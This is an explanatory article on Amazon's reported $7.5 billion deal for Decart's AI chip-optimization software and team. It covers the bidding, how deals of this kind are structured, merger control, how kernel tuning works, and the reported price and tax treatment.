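# Amazon's purchase of Decart's technology and team: how the deal is structured and how regulators may treat it

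## Decart, its suitors and the ways to buy a company

The brothers Dean and Orian Leitersdorf founded Decart, an Israeli artificial intelligence company, with Moshe Shalev in 2023. On 23 November 2026 Amazon announced an agreement to buy Decart's optimization technology and hire its founders, researchers and engineers. Amazon did not disclose the price. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Amazon would pay about $7.5 billion and would not get Decart's own AI models (Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart's AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*). The deal still needed regulatory clearance when it was announced.

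Decart has two lines of work. It began with the aim of cutting the cost of running language models, according to the Israeli business daily Globes in *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026). It still sells software for this, the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), which makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on different makers' chips. Decart also builds its own models. *Amazon in talks to buy AI chip software startup Decart* (Dina, 2026) describes Lucy, which changes live video as it plays, and Oasis, which creates interactive worlds for robots and other machines that act in physical space.

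Decart has not disclosed its revenue. Unnamed market sources told Globes in August 2026 that its sales were low and that it had changed its product focus. Reports differ on where the company is based. Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026) places it in Tel Aviv, while Dina places it in San Francisco with a team in Tel Aviv. That team's location later became a sticking point with one bidder.

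Investors valued Decart highly well before any buyer appeared. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, the company raised $153 million in three funding rounds within 11 months, the last at a valuation of $3.1 billion. A valuation here is the price of the whole company implied by what new investors pay for their shares. In May 2026 Decart raised another $300 million at a valuation of nearly $4 billion. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, led the round, and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, joined as a new investor. These rounds total $453 million, in line with the $450 million that Globes reports Decart has raised since its founding. Earlier backers include the venture firms Sequoia and Benchmark and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI.

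Amazon, by contrast, first dealt with Decart as a supplier. It designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, to compete with Nvidia's, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, offered Decart early access to them in 2025 after meeting the founders. That December, Decart ran its video model live on the newest version, Trainium3, at Amazon's annual cloud conference. Amazon's press release for the chip, *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025), credited Decart with generating real-time video four times faster than on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, at half the cost. That is a vendor's figure for one favourable task and is weak evidence of performance on other workloads. Still, CTech described Decart as one of the first companies to show gains from running its model on Amazon's chips instead of Nvidia's, which was valuable publicity for Trainium. By August 2026 the two companies also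 had a partnership agreement that let Amazon's cloud customers use Decart's technology.

### The bidding, August to November 2026

News of a sale broke on 10 August 2026, three months after the funding round. Globes reported that Decart had entered negotiations after receiving offers of about $5 billion, one of them believed to be from Nvidia. The same morning, NEWSru.co.il's *"Калькалист": израильский стартап Decart отказал NVIDIA* (2026) cited a report in the business daily Calcalist that Decart had already turned Nvidia down in favour of a larger investor, whose identity was unclear, at a price of $6 billion to $7 billion.

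A few days later, on 13 August, Dina (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* that the suitor was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which was then preparing to list its shares on the stock market. The deal would have been Anthropic's largest acquisition. Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026), published the next day, said Amazon was reportedly considering a bid in an auction that had also drawn interest from SpaceX and from Nebius, a cloud computing company.

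Accounts of Nvidia's bid differ. Simply Wall St reports that Nvidia left the talks, while Globes' *Amazon in talks to buy Israel's Decart at $7b valuation* (2026) reports that the founders rejected Nvidia's offer and that it was higher than Anthropic's. Both could be describing the same event, since a rejected bidder also leaves the talks. If Globes is right, the founders turned down the larger sum in favor of shares in a company about to go public, presumably because they expected those shares to rise. But nearly everything known about the auction comes from unnamed sources, and anyone on the selling side benefits from reports of rival bids, so the August figures are best treated as rough.

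Anthropic withdrew in September after completing due diligence, a buyer's inspection of a target's books, contracts and technology before it commits to a purchase. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Walks Away From ₹52,800 Crore Deal To Acquire Decart AI*, reported that the two companies might still work together. Gilead (2026), in *גלובס מגלה* ("Globes reveals"), offered two possible reasons for the collapse: Anthropic's demand that Decart move its core operations and its best people to San Francisco, and strategic considerations ahead of the stock market listing. Dina likewise reports that the founders refused to move much of the team out of Tel Aviv. The dispute over relocation is a plausible explanation, but not an established one. A month later Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon in talks with AI startup Decart over possible $7B acquisition*, still considered Anthropic's reason unclear, and Anthropic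 may also have disliked something it found during due diligence.

Decart then seems to have had fewer options than the August reports suggested. According to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026), Nvidia declined to reopen negotiations after Anthropic left. On 11 October the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart for around $7 billion, more than Anthropic had reportedly offered. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to its account in The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026). The same account said a deal could come soon if no other suitor emerged, and none did publicly.

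The announcement came six weeks later. Anadolu Ajansı's *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor*, a Turkish news agency's close paraphrase of Amazon's statement, reports that the two sides had signed an agreement but not completed the deal. Completion depends on the usual closing conditions, including regulatory approvals.

### Three ways to buy a startup

Reporters have described the transaction both as a purchase of Decart and as a purchase of its technology, which are legally different.

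Suppose a startup named Quillon has 50 employees and two products, a photo app and a program that compresses data. It owns patents on the compression program. It owes a bank $10 million, and a former supplier is suing it. The founders hold 60% of the shares and outside investors hold 40%. A large technology company wants the compression program and the people who wrote it, and is willing to spend $100 million.

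In a **share purchase**, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares. The founders get $60 million and the investors get $40 million, unless special terms change the split. Quillon continues as a legal entity under a new owner, so the buyer gets everything in it, including the unwanted photo app, the debt and the lawsuit. The employees still work for Quillon, and the old shareholders no longer have a stake in it.

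In an **asset purchase**, the buyer chooses which of the company's assets to buy. Here it buys the compression program and its patents, and pays the $100 million to Quillon, not to its shareholders. Quillon keeps the photo app, the debt and the lawsuit. If it repays the bank and pays out the remaining $90 million, the founders receive $54 million and the investors $36 million, before tax and whatever the lawsuit costs. It could also keep the money and continue in business. Employees can't be bought as assets, so the buyer generally has to offer jobs to the engineers it wants, though some countries have rules that transfer staff along with a business when it changes hands. Transferring customer contracts may require the customers' consent.

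A **license-and-hire deal** doesn't change who owns the company or the technology. The buyer might pay Quillon $70 million to license the compression program and spend the other $30 million on salaries, bonuses and stock to hire the founders and a dozen engineers. If the license is non-exclusive, Quillon can also license the program to the buyer's competitors. Its investors keep their shares in a company that now has $70 million but has lost the people who understood its main product.

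Amazon has done a deal of this kind with Covariant, a warehouse robotics startup. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, reported in *Amazon hires Covariant founders, inks licensing deal with robotics AI startup* that Amazon took a non-exclusive license to Covariant's models. Three co-founders and about a quarter of the staff were to join Amazon, and Covariant was to keep operating independently.

Investors share only in what the buyer pays for the company or its property. Engineers' pay in their new jobs does not pass through Quillon. The same is true in an asset purchase with hiring attached, and even in a share purchase the buyer can set money aside for people who stay. Founders who are both large shareholders and future employees have an interest in both kinds of payment.

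Amazon describes the Decart deal as buying technology and hiring people, which most resembles an asset purchase. However, Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) reports an agreement to acquire the company. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if Bloomberg's source is right about the models, because an ordinary share purchase would include them. Decart could first move the models into a separate company and then sell its shares, but nobody has reported this.

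Much of the commentary on startup deals uses the term **acquihire** for a deal whose main aim is to bring a company's staff into the buyer. The term describes the deal's purpose, and an acquihire has no fixed legal form. If Quillon's buyer purchased all the shares, closed both products and moved the engineers to other work, that would be an acquihire. It would also be an acquihire if the buyer signed a license it never intended to use and made a dozen job offers. GeekWire's headline for the Covariant deal used "reverse acquihire", a variant that journalists have applied to license-and-hire deals.

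Whether the word fits Decart depends on what Amazon mainly wanted, and the evidence is mixed. In August, before Amazon's interest became public, market sources told Globes they thought Decart would attract buyers more for its concentration of engineers and AI experts than for its products. They were speaking of buyers in general. Amazon had worked with Decart since 2025 and had seen its models run on Trainium, and it said it was buying the optimization technology. It probably wanted both the team and the technology. Software that gets more work out of a chip needs revising whenever the chip changes, so it would be worth much less to Amazon without the engineers who wrote it.

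### Why the form matters to merger control

**Merger control** is the body of law that lets public authorities review acquisitions and block them, often before completion. It exists because acquisitions can reduce competition. A firm that buys its closest rival no longer has to match that rival's prices, and a firm that buys a supplier its rivals depend on can cut them off or give them worse service. Authorities prefer to review deals beforehand because a completed merger is hard to undo. By the time a court rules, the buyer may have combined the products and staff may have left.

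Such laws have to define the transactions they cover, so a deal's legal form matters. The plainest case is buying all of a company's shares. Buying its main assets can have much the same effect on a market. So, in some circumstances, can licensing its technology and hiring its leading people, since the company left behind may be too weak to compete. Yet in the last case no shares change hands and the startup still owns its technology, so the parties can argue that no acquisition took place. Sherwood News' *Amazon acquires AI startup one employee at a time*, written when Amazon hired the founders of the startup Adept in 2024, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its deal with another AI startup, Inflection, to avoid an antitrust review. An investigation doesn't prove that this was the motive, and buyers can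 have other reasons for choosing a license, such as not wanting a startup's debts.

Regulators can review Amazon's deal with Decart even though Amazon describes it as a purchase of technology and a hiring of people. Amazon has made completion conditional on regulatory approvals, which means it expects to need some regulator's consent before Decart's technology changes hands. The condition does not by itself show that a competition authority will examine the deal, since governments also screen some transactions on other grounds, such as foreign investment.

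## What Amazon agreed to buy and what it left out

Goldberg (2026) reports in *Amazon announces $7.5 billion deal for Israeli AI technology* that Amazon agreed to buy the proprietary technology behind DOS, Decart's optimization software, and to bring in the company's founders, researchers and engineers. Amazon gave no completion date, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *アマゾン、AI新興Decartの最適化技術を買い取りへ 共同創業者3人と研究陣も移籍* (2026).

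On its news page, Amazon says the deal is meant to improve its own inference (running a finished AI model to get results) and to make its custom chips perform better "so more customers can train and run AI models faster and at lower cost". Amazon publicly describes acquiring a technology and a team and how it will use them, but mentions neither a license nor a purchase of Decart itself.

Most of the other reported details, including the price and the exclusion of Decart's AI models, come from unnamed sources. *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* (Deutscher, 2026) states the exclusion as fact. But it relies on Bloomberg for the price and names no other source for the exclusion, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

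Globes calls the deal an acquisition of Decart and says Amazon is making it through Annapurna Labs, its chip design arm. It expects the technology to go into Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. Globes also calculates the founders' proceeds from their Decart shares, which is consistent with a share purchase but does not prove one. Other Israeli outlets, including Goldberg's Israel National News, keep to Amazon's description of a technology purchase. Globes may simply be using "acquire Decart" as shorthand for taking its core technology and staff. Amazon's wording deserves more weight on the legal form because Amazon signed the contract.

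### How the optimization software works

An AI model runs as a long series of calculations on large arrays of numbers. The chip that runs it has many arithmetic units, a small amount of fast memory next to them, and a much larger memory that is slower to reach. A **kernel** is a small program that carries out one step of the series, such as multiplying two arrays, across many parts of the chip at once. Running a model often means starting thousands of kernels, one after another.

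Much of the time is spent moving numbers rather than calculating with them. **Kernel fusion** reduces this movement by combining several kernels into one. Suppose a model has to double each number in an array of one million, add 3, and replace any negative result with zero. The number 5 becomes 10, then 13, and stays 13. The number −4 becomes −8, then −5, then 0.

With three separate kernels, the chip fetches all the numbers from main memory, doubles them and writes them back. It does the same to add 3 and again to remove the negatives, for a total of three million reads and three million writes. A fused kernel fetches each number once, performs all three steps while the number is in fast memory, and writes only the final result. That takes one million reads and one million writes, a third of the traffic.

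If the chip can move a trillion numbers a second, the separate kernels need 6 microseconds for memory traffic and the fused kernel needs 2. Both versions do the same three million simple operations, which take a modern AI chip far less than a microsecond. So the fused version is about three times faster and gives the same answer. It also avoids the small delay of starting each extra kernel.

Fusion works by cutting memory traffic, so it helps less when a chip multiplies two large arrays. The chip uses each number it fetches many times, and arithmetic limits its speed. A fused kernel also has to keep more data in fast memory, and the data no longer fits if an engineer combines too many steps. An engineer or a program has to choose which steps to combine and how much of the array to process at a time, and these choices are a large part of what engineers call tuning.

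A **compiler** does some of this automatically. Developers usually describe a model without reference to a particular chip, and the compiler translates that description into instructions for the chosen chip, optimizing them as it goes. Deutscher gives the example of Amazon's compiler for Trainium, which can store a model's numbers in a more compact form. Using 8 bits per number instead of 16 halves the memory traffic, usually with some loss of precision.

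Decart's product page, *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, places DOS between the model and the chip, where it tunes the kernels, the compilers and the runtime (the software that schedules the work while the model is in use). Deutscher writes that Decart has not explained in detail how DOS works, though it disclosed in July 2026 that a model it built with DOS uses kernel fusion. Fusion is a standard technique that other companies' compilers also use. Whatever sets DOS apart must be how well or how quickly it makes tuning choices, and outsiders can't check that from what Decart has published.

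Moving a model from one maker's chips to another's normally takes a lot of this work, because the chips are built differently. Nvidia's GPUs contain many small processors that each run many tasks in parallel. Google's TPUs pass data through large grids of multipliers. Trainium also has such a grid, plus separate units for other kinds of calculation, and programmers who write kernels for it have to manage its fast memory closely. A kernel written in Nvidia's programming language won't run on Trainium, and a rewritten one can be slow if it keeps choices that suited the old chip.

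If a chip's grid is 128 multipliers wide and a model's arrays are 192 numbers wide, the chip needs two passes, and the second fills only half the grid, wasting a quarter of the capacity. An engineer could rearrange the work to fill the gap, or change the model so that its arrays are 256 wide, which fills both passes. After each change, engineers have to measure the speed and check that the model still gives good results. A large model has many kernels that need this work, and developers who have already done it for Nvidia's chips have little reason to repeat it for others. Decart sells DOS as a way to avoid this work, by tuning each model to each chip so that customers can run it wherever computing is cheapest or most available.

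### Decart's figures for speed and cost

All of the performance figures come from the company itself, which published most of them in its May 2026 funding announcement and on the DOS product page.

| Claim | Compared with | Conditions given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times better cost efficiency | Not stated | None | Decart, May 2026 |
| Live AI 8 times faster | "Any comparable system" | Equivalent hardware | Decart, May 2026 |
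| Over 1,600 tokens (pieces of text) per second | Industry average of about 200 | AI agents; no model or chip named | Decart, May 2026 |
| 1,500 tokens per second | Not stated | The open model gpt-oss 120b; no chip named | Decart, product page |
| 8 times more tokens per second on TPUs | An undefined "baseline" | None | Decart, product page |
| 30 times more video frames per second on Trainium | An undefined "baseline" | None | Decart, product page |
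| Responses up to 3 times faster per user | "Leading systems", not named | None | Decart, product page |

Decart claims eight times the speed of an industry average for text, but at most three times the speed of leading systems. Amazon has its own compiler and chip engineers, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to what DOS could add there. The hundredfold saving is the hardest to interpret, because Decart doesn't give the baseline and Deutscher describes the saving as applying only to some neural networks.

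There is also a limit to how much tuning alone can speed up a model. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity that goes into the model's own calculations. If a model's utilization is already 40%, perfect tuning can make it at most 2.5 times faster. A 30-fold gain from tuning alone would require a starting utilization of about 3% or less. Utilization can be that low, for example when someone runs an untuned model on a new chip for a single user. Otherwise, some of the gain has to come from changing the model itself, by shrinking it or storing its numbers in fewer bits. Decart lists "hardware-aware model design" as part of DOS. That is legitimate engineering, but a customer who wants to keep its model as it is would benefit less.

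GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) reports that the company says it cut processing latency for live video in an early test on Trainium. The delay between receiving an image and finishing work on it fell from 40 milliseconds to 10. A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new one about every 33 milliseconds, so at 10 milliseconds the chip finishes one frame well before the next arrives. The test covers only this stage of the job, and a viewer would also notice delays in the camera and the network.

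Amazon has also given a figure. In Decart's May announcement, Nafea Bshara, a vice president at Annapurna Labs, said that the video model Lucy2 exceeded 80% utilization on Trainium3. This is better evidence than a comparison with an unnamed baseline, because utilization is a defined measure and Amazon knows its own chip. Deutscher puts Trainium3's peak at 2.52 quadrillion calculations a second in an 8-bit number format. If Lucy2 uses that format, which Bshara didn't specify, it does about 2 quadrillion useful calculations a second. But Amazon sells Trainium, so it had an interest in a good number. Decart had also adapted Lucy2's design to the chip, so the result shows what its engineers can do when they control both the model and the software. It is weaker evidence of how much DOS helps a model that someone else designed.

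### What Amazon gains for Trainium

Higher utilization means Amazon needs fewer chips for the same work. If its engineers could raise a model's utilization from 40% to 60%, 100 chips would do the work of 150. Amazon would save on chips and electricity in running its own AI services and could offer cloud customers more computing per dollar.

Amazon also wants customers to choose Trainium. According to Peddie (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*, Amazon plans to sell the chips beyond its own data centers, which makes it more important that the software is easy to use. Amazon's staff can deal with much of the difficulty inside those data centers, but a company that installs Trainium in its own building will presumably want its models to run well without months of help from Amazon. Peddie's article presents the deal as aimed at Nvidia's advantage with developers. This seems right,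 because a chip that is cheap and fast on paper can still lose out if moving to it takes a year of engineering.

How Amazon will use DOS is less clear. Deutscher notes that Decart has not made clear whether it offers DOS as an alternative to chipmakers' own compilers. Amazon could build parts of DOS into its own compiler, so that every Trainium customer benefits without doing anything. It could also keep DOS as a separate product or reserve it for its own models. Amazon's statement does not rule out any of these options.

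The engineers matter about as much as the code, because someone will have to revise it for each new chip. New kinds of AI model will also bring sequences of calculations that need tuning. The team could help Amazon design its chips too, because the engineers have tuned the same models for Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips and know where each chip wastes time.

Amazon already had good evidence about this team because it had watched the engineers work on its own hardware for more than a year, which few buyers of a startup can do. KIRO 7's *Amazon signs deal reportedly worth $7.5 billion for Decart technology* (2026) reports Amazon's view that the companies' collaboration since 2025 has produced strong performance. In May, Bshara said that Decart had been among the first in the world to optimize for Trainium3. Globes reports that he then led the acquisition on Amazon's side. In the November announcement,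 Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's AI models and custom chips, praised a "technologically fearless team", a phrase close to one Bshara had used six months earlier, though praise in a press release is weak evidence.

### The models that Amazon is reportedly not buying

Decart calls both Lucy and Oasis world models, meaning models that simulate how a scene changes over time and in response to a user's actions. Deutscher says the newest versions are Lucy 2.5, built to create content with very little delay, and Oasis 3, built to generate training data for robots. But Decart's website already advertises Lucy 2.6.

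These were important parts of Decart's work. In its May announcement, Decart described itself as a research lab building world models and said businesses were already using Lucy for virtual try-on in online shops, advertising inside videos, and live streaming. In August 2026, Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, listed DOS, Oasis and Lucy as the three layers of Decart's technology, of which Amazon is taking one if Bloomberg's source is right.

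Neither company has explained why the deal leaves out Decart's models. Amazon may think it can build such models itself once it has the team, or the two sides may have failed to agree on what the models were worth. The choice is odd because Decart's partnership with Amazon's cloud business covers these models, so Amazon has been helping to sell products it apparently does not want to own. It is not known whether the partnership will continue.

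Separating the models from DOS will also take some care, because Lucy and Oasis both run on it. Decart says on its product page that DOS is what makes generation fast enough for live use, and that it lets Lucy edit video in under 40 milliseconds. If Amazon comes to own DOS, whoever keeps the models will need Amazon's permission to continue using it, or will have to replace it with software that may be slower. The usual solution is a license back, in which the seller keeps the right to use the technology for stated purposes. Decart may well have negotiated one, but neither side has mentioned it.

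### What neither company has disclosed

"Acquire" suggests that Amazon will own the technology. Under such a deal, which lawyers call an assignment, Decart would transfer its copyrights, patents and trade secrets to Amazon and could then use them only with Amazon's consent. But companies sometimes also say they have acquired technology when they have taken an exclusive license, which leaves the original owner with legal title but few other rights. An assignment is the more natural reading, and Anadolu Ajansı's paraphrase of the statement uses the ordinary Turkish verb for buying. However, the contract isn't public, and a paraphrase can't establish which kind of deal it is.

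The phrase "the technology behind" DOS plainly covers code and know-how, but it may or may not cover the product's name and customer contracts. Decart said in May that it was earning "significant revenue" by licensing DOS to cloud providers and AI labs, but it named no amount. If its sales are as low as market sources told Globes, the contracts may be worth little compared with the reported price, though they still matter to the customers who depend on them.

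Amazon might take over these contracts and become the supplier, or the contracts might run out. Decart might also keep them and serve the customers under a license from Amazon, though it would struggle to do so without its engineers. Some of the customers may compete with Amazon in cloud computing. DOS also runs on Nvidia's and Google's chips, which Amazon has less reason to support than Decart had, and its product page lists chip manufacturers among the intended customers. Amazon has made no public commitment to keep DOS available on other companies' hardware.

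The number of people who will move is also unknown. Globes mentions hundreds of employees in its breakdown of who owns the company's shares, but Amazon has said only that the founders will bring their team of researchers and engineers. Read literally, that excludes people in sales, finance and other business roles. It is also unclear what will happen to researchers who work mainly on the models. Contrary Research reports that Decart has offices in Tel Aviv, San Francisco and New York, and that Kfir Aberman, a founding member but not one of the three co-founders, leads the San Francisco research center. No report has said whether Aberman or that office will join Amazon.

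These gaps make it hard to say what will remain of Decart. Taken at face value, the reports describe a company that keeps Lucy and Oasis but loses its founders, its core technology, and the researchers and engineers who built the models and the technology. It could hire new people and keep selling the models, sell them outright to another buyer, or close and distribute its money to shareholders. Dean Leitersdorf, Decart's chief executive, said only that joining Amazon would let the team pursue its mission faster than it could alone. A small company could keep two existing models running for a while if it had the right to use DOS. Improving them without a research team would be much harder, and they would soon fall behind the video and world models that other companies are developing. Unless much of the current team stays, the models are probably worth more to a buyer with its own researchers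 than to Decart.

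## The reported price and how it is paid

Neither Amazon nor Decart has given a price, so every figure comes from journalists and their sources. Those figures rose from about $5.5 billion to about $7.5 billion between October and late November, and they may not all include the same things.

### Where the figures come from

The lowest reported figure is about $5.5 billion, which Calcalist said Amazon offered in October. *Amazon Nears $7.5 Billion Deal for AI Startup Decart* (Faisal, 2026) relays that report, along with Calcalist's later, higher figure and those of the Financial Times and The Information, a technology news site. *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (Globes, 2026) gave a number similar to the higher figures a few days before the signing. On 23 November, Calcalist reporters Golan Hazani and Sophie Shulman wrote on the news site ynet that the parties had signed the night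 before.

| Date (2026) | Outlet | Figure | Reported form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Calcalist, relayed by Faisal | About $5.5 billion | – |
| 11 October | Wall Street Journal | About $7 billion | – |
| Week before the signing | Calcalist, relayed by Faisal | Over $7 billion, or nearly $7.5 billion with earnouts | Cash, stock, deferred payments and earnouts |
| 19 November | Globes | Over $7 billion | Cash and stock, with five-year incentives |
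| 21 November | Financial Times; The Information | $7.5 billion | – |
| 23 November | Hazani and Shulman | $7.5 billion | Cash and shares, in several payments |
| 23 November | Globes | Over $7.5 billion | "Structured in shares", with five-year targets |
| 23 November | Bloomberg | About $7.5 billion | – |

The price may have climbed steadily, as Faisal describes, but the two October figures came from different newspapers and could be conflicting reports of a single offer. Such figures can be imprecise. CTech's *Decart*, which lists headlines from Calcalist's English-language site, puts Anthropic's offer at $6 billion on 13 August, $7 billion three days later and roughly $6 billion again on 8 September.

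The last step, from $7 billion to $7.5 billion, may simply reflect whether reporters counted **earnouts**, which Amazon would owe only if the team met agreed targets. In Calcalist's account, Amazon would pay more than $7 billion in cash, stock and **deferred payments**, which come later and often only if the sellers stay with the buyer. Earnouts could bring the total to nearly $7.5 billion. The Yeshiva World's *$7.5 BILLION DEAL* (2026), a summary of the Israeli coverage, puts the deal at "up to" $7.5 billion. Globes reports more than $7.5 billion, which doesn't fit this explanation, but $7.5 billion is probably close to the most that Amazon will pay. The guaranteed part would then be smaller, and nobody has reported its size.

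The Financial Times, The Information and Bloomberg agree on the price, but the same few people may have spoken to all three, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Bloomberg cites one person. Still, two Israeli newspapers that had followed the sale since August reported a similar figure. The reports are more likely to be wrong about what the figure includes than to be far off on its size.

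Calcalist also reported, again according to Faisal, that changes to the deal's legal structure had delayed the talks, and that the two sides settled most of the open issues in the week before the signing. Neither company has said what changed. Amazon may have switched from buying Decart's shares to buying its technology, since the October reports describe a purchase of the company and Amazon's announcement does not. The change could also have concerned tax, or the removal of the models from the deal. If the models were removed during the talks, the reported price did not fall as a result, which would suggest that Amazon had put little value on them.

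### Cash, shares or both

Globes appears to contradict Calcalist on the form of payment. Its announcement-day article describes a deal "structured in shares", which could mean that Amazon pays with its own shares or that it buys Decart's. But the same article calculates the founders' tax as if Amazon were paying entirely in cash, then considers what would happen if they chose to take some Amazon shares. Neither makes sense if Amazon is paying only in shares. Four days earlier, Globes had itself reported a mix of cash and stock. The apparent conflict therefore comes from one loosely worded sentence, and a mix of cash and shares is much better supported. The proportions are still unknown.

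The proportions matter because shares can change in value before they are delivered. If Amazon promises a founder $1 billion in shares when each share costs $250, that is 4 million shares. If the price then falls to $200 and the contract fixes the number of shares, the founder receives shares worth $800 million. If the contract instead fixes the dollar amount, the founder receives 5 million shares, and Amazon's other shareholders bear the cost because each owns a slightly smaller part of the company.

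Amazon's shares have a market price, and the founders could sell them when they receive them unless the contract forbids it. Anthropic's shares did not yet trade, and Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires* estimated in August that only a few hundred million dollars of Anthropic's $6 billion offer would be cash. The founders take less risk on the value of the shares with Amazon than they would have with Anthropic, but they may wait longer for their money.

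The two newspapers also differ on how much depends on the targets. Globes reports that the whole deal is contingent on them. Calcalist's figures leave less than $500 million for earnouts, under 7% of the total. If Calcalist is right, and the deferred payments don't have their own targets, the founders' money depends far more on staying on than on results.

No report gives the targets. The engineers could do a lot to meet a target for how fast a given model runs on Trainium, but a target for the number of outside customers using Trainium would also depend on Amazon's prices, chip supply and sales staff. Sellers who accept an earnout often ask the buyer to promise enough people and money to reach the target. Buyers tend to resist because such a promise limits how they can run the business afterwards.

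### How Globes divides the money

Globes reports that Decart's three founders hold about 64% of the shares, or about $4.8 billion of the $7.5 billion. It puts the average at $1.5 billion per founder, although a third of $4.8 billion is $1.6 billion. Founders and employees together hold about 70%, which leaves the employees with about 6%, or about $450 million.

That matches the sum in Gilead (2026), *אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים* ("Amazon is buying Decart and about 100 employees are on their way to becoming millionaires"). The average would be $4.5 million per employee, though early employees of a startup usually hold far more than recent hires. Globes' English article mentions "hundreds of employees", which looks like a mistake, since Globes counted 89 in Israel and 17 in the United States in August.

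The remaining 30% belongs to investors, who would receive $2.25 billion, five times the roughly $450 million that Decart has raised. According to Globes, US funds hold most of the investors' shares, including Benchmark, Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Zeev Ventures. Investors who bought shares in May, at a valuation of nearly $4 billion, would almost double their money in about six months.

The arithmetic is correct, but the ownership figures are uncertain. Globes attributed the 64% to "industry estimates" in August, and each percentage point is worth $75 million at this price. The method also assumes that every share has the same rights. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them recover their investment before other shareholders receive anything. Under most such terms, investors must choose between their money back and their percentage, and here the percentage is worth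 far more. Some terms let investors take both. If all of Decart's investors had such terms, they would receive $450 million first and then 30% of the rest, about $315 million more than in Globes' division.

### What an asset purchase would leave

Globes treats the $7.5 billion as the price of Decart's shares. In an asset purchase, Decart itself would normally receive the money and might owe tax on its gain. Its shareholders would then pay tax on whatever it distributed to them.

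The table below is a hypothetical example, not an estimate of anyone's actual tax. It assumes that Amazon pays the full $7.5 billion in cash at once, and that an Israeli company owns the technology, has no costs or losses to deduct from the price, and distributes everything left after tax to its shareholders. It uses Israel's standard company tax rate of 23% and, for the founders, the 35% that Globes gives as their maximum rate (30% capital gains tax plus a 5% surtax). Large shareholders face the same top rate on dividends.

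| Hypothetical, in $ billions | Share purchase | Asset purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon pays | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Company tax at 23% | 0 | 1.73 |
| Left for shareholders | 7.50 | 5.78 |
| Founders' 64% | 4.80 | 3.70 |
| Founders' tax at 35% | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Founders keep | 3.12 | 2.40 |
| Employees' 6%, before their own tax | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Investors' 30%, before their own tax | 2.25 | 1.73 |

The founders end up with about $720 million less in the asset purchase, and the investors receive about $520 million less. Amazon would have to pay about $9.7 billion to make up the difference. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to resist an asset purchase or ask for more money. A buyer sometimes has reason to pay part of the extra amount, because it can usually deduct the cost of purchased technology from its taxable profits over several years.

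Decart's actual tax bill could be well below the one in the table. Israel taxes some technology companies at reduced rates, and Decart may qualify. Deducting past losses from the gain would save less, only about $100 million even if Decart had lost all of the $450 million it raised. If a US company in the group owns the technology, US tax rules would apply to much of the gain. Reports disagree on where Decart is based. The shareholders would still own Decart and anything left in it, including the models. Selling those later would bring them more money, which Globes' division leaves out.

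Another possible structure is the one Microsoft used in Israel in 2017 to buy Hexadite, a cybersecurity startup. According to the District Court of Tel Aviv – Jaffa's *Hexadite Ltd. v. Tel Aviv 3 Tax Assessor* (2025), Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary agreed to buy the startup's shares for $75 million. The day after the purchase closed, Hexadite sold its intellectual property to the American parent company, and about three weeks later it transferred its staff to the Israeli subsidiary. Hexadite owed tax on selling its assets, but Microsoft already owned it by then, so the tax did not come out of the former shareholders' proceeds.

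Amazon could do something similar once Decart had moved its models elsewhere, and Globes' division would then be fairly accurate. This would also help explain why Israeli newspapers describe the purchase of a company while Amazon refers to technology and a team.

Payment in shares can change when tax is due. In November Globes wrote that founders who took Amazon shares would owe tax only when they sold them. Racheli Guz-Lavi, a tax lawyer whom Globes had quoted in August on the Anthropic offer, said that receiving shares is itself taxable, but that sellers can postpone the tax if they meet certain legal conditions and obtain the required approvals. The amount they owe then depends on the price at which they sell. Her remarks concerned shareholders who exchange their shares for the buyer's. In an asset purchase, Decart itself would receive the Amazon shares, and the same relief might not be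 available.

### Paying people to stay

Globes and Calcalist both report that the founders have committed to five years at Amazon. Globes adds that they will receive most of their money in the later years, and calls the term exceptionally long. Hexadite's founders, by comparison, had to stay for three years.

According to Faisal, Calcalist also reported that the founders promised not to start a competing business. It is unclear how long the promise lasts or what would count as competing. If it ends with the five years, it would matter mainly for a founder who left early. Courts are generally more willing to enforce such a promise against someone who has sold a business than against an ordinary employee, so Amazon has a reason to tie it to the sale.

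Deferring payment changes what Amazon is paying for. If a founder is due $1.6 billion for shares and Amazon pays it all at closing, the founder could resign the next day and keep it, so the money is plainly payment for the shares. If Amazon instead pays $400 million at closing and withholds the other $1.2 billion unless the founder stays for five years, most of the money depends on future work, even if the contract calls it a price for shares.

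The parties in the Hexadite case argued over this. Microsoft held back about $3.1 million from each of the three founders, on condition that they stayed, but paid the other shareholders unconditionally. Hexadite argued that the held-back sums were in substance retention bonuses and did not reflect the value of its assets. The tax assessor replied that the contract described them as part of the share price, and that the founders got the same price per share as everyone else. Microsoft had also already put the money in a trust account, where the founders chose how to invest it. Hexadite had an interest in its argument because a lower value for the assets meant less company tax.

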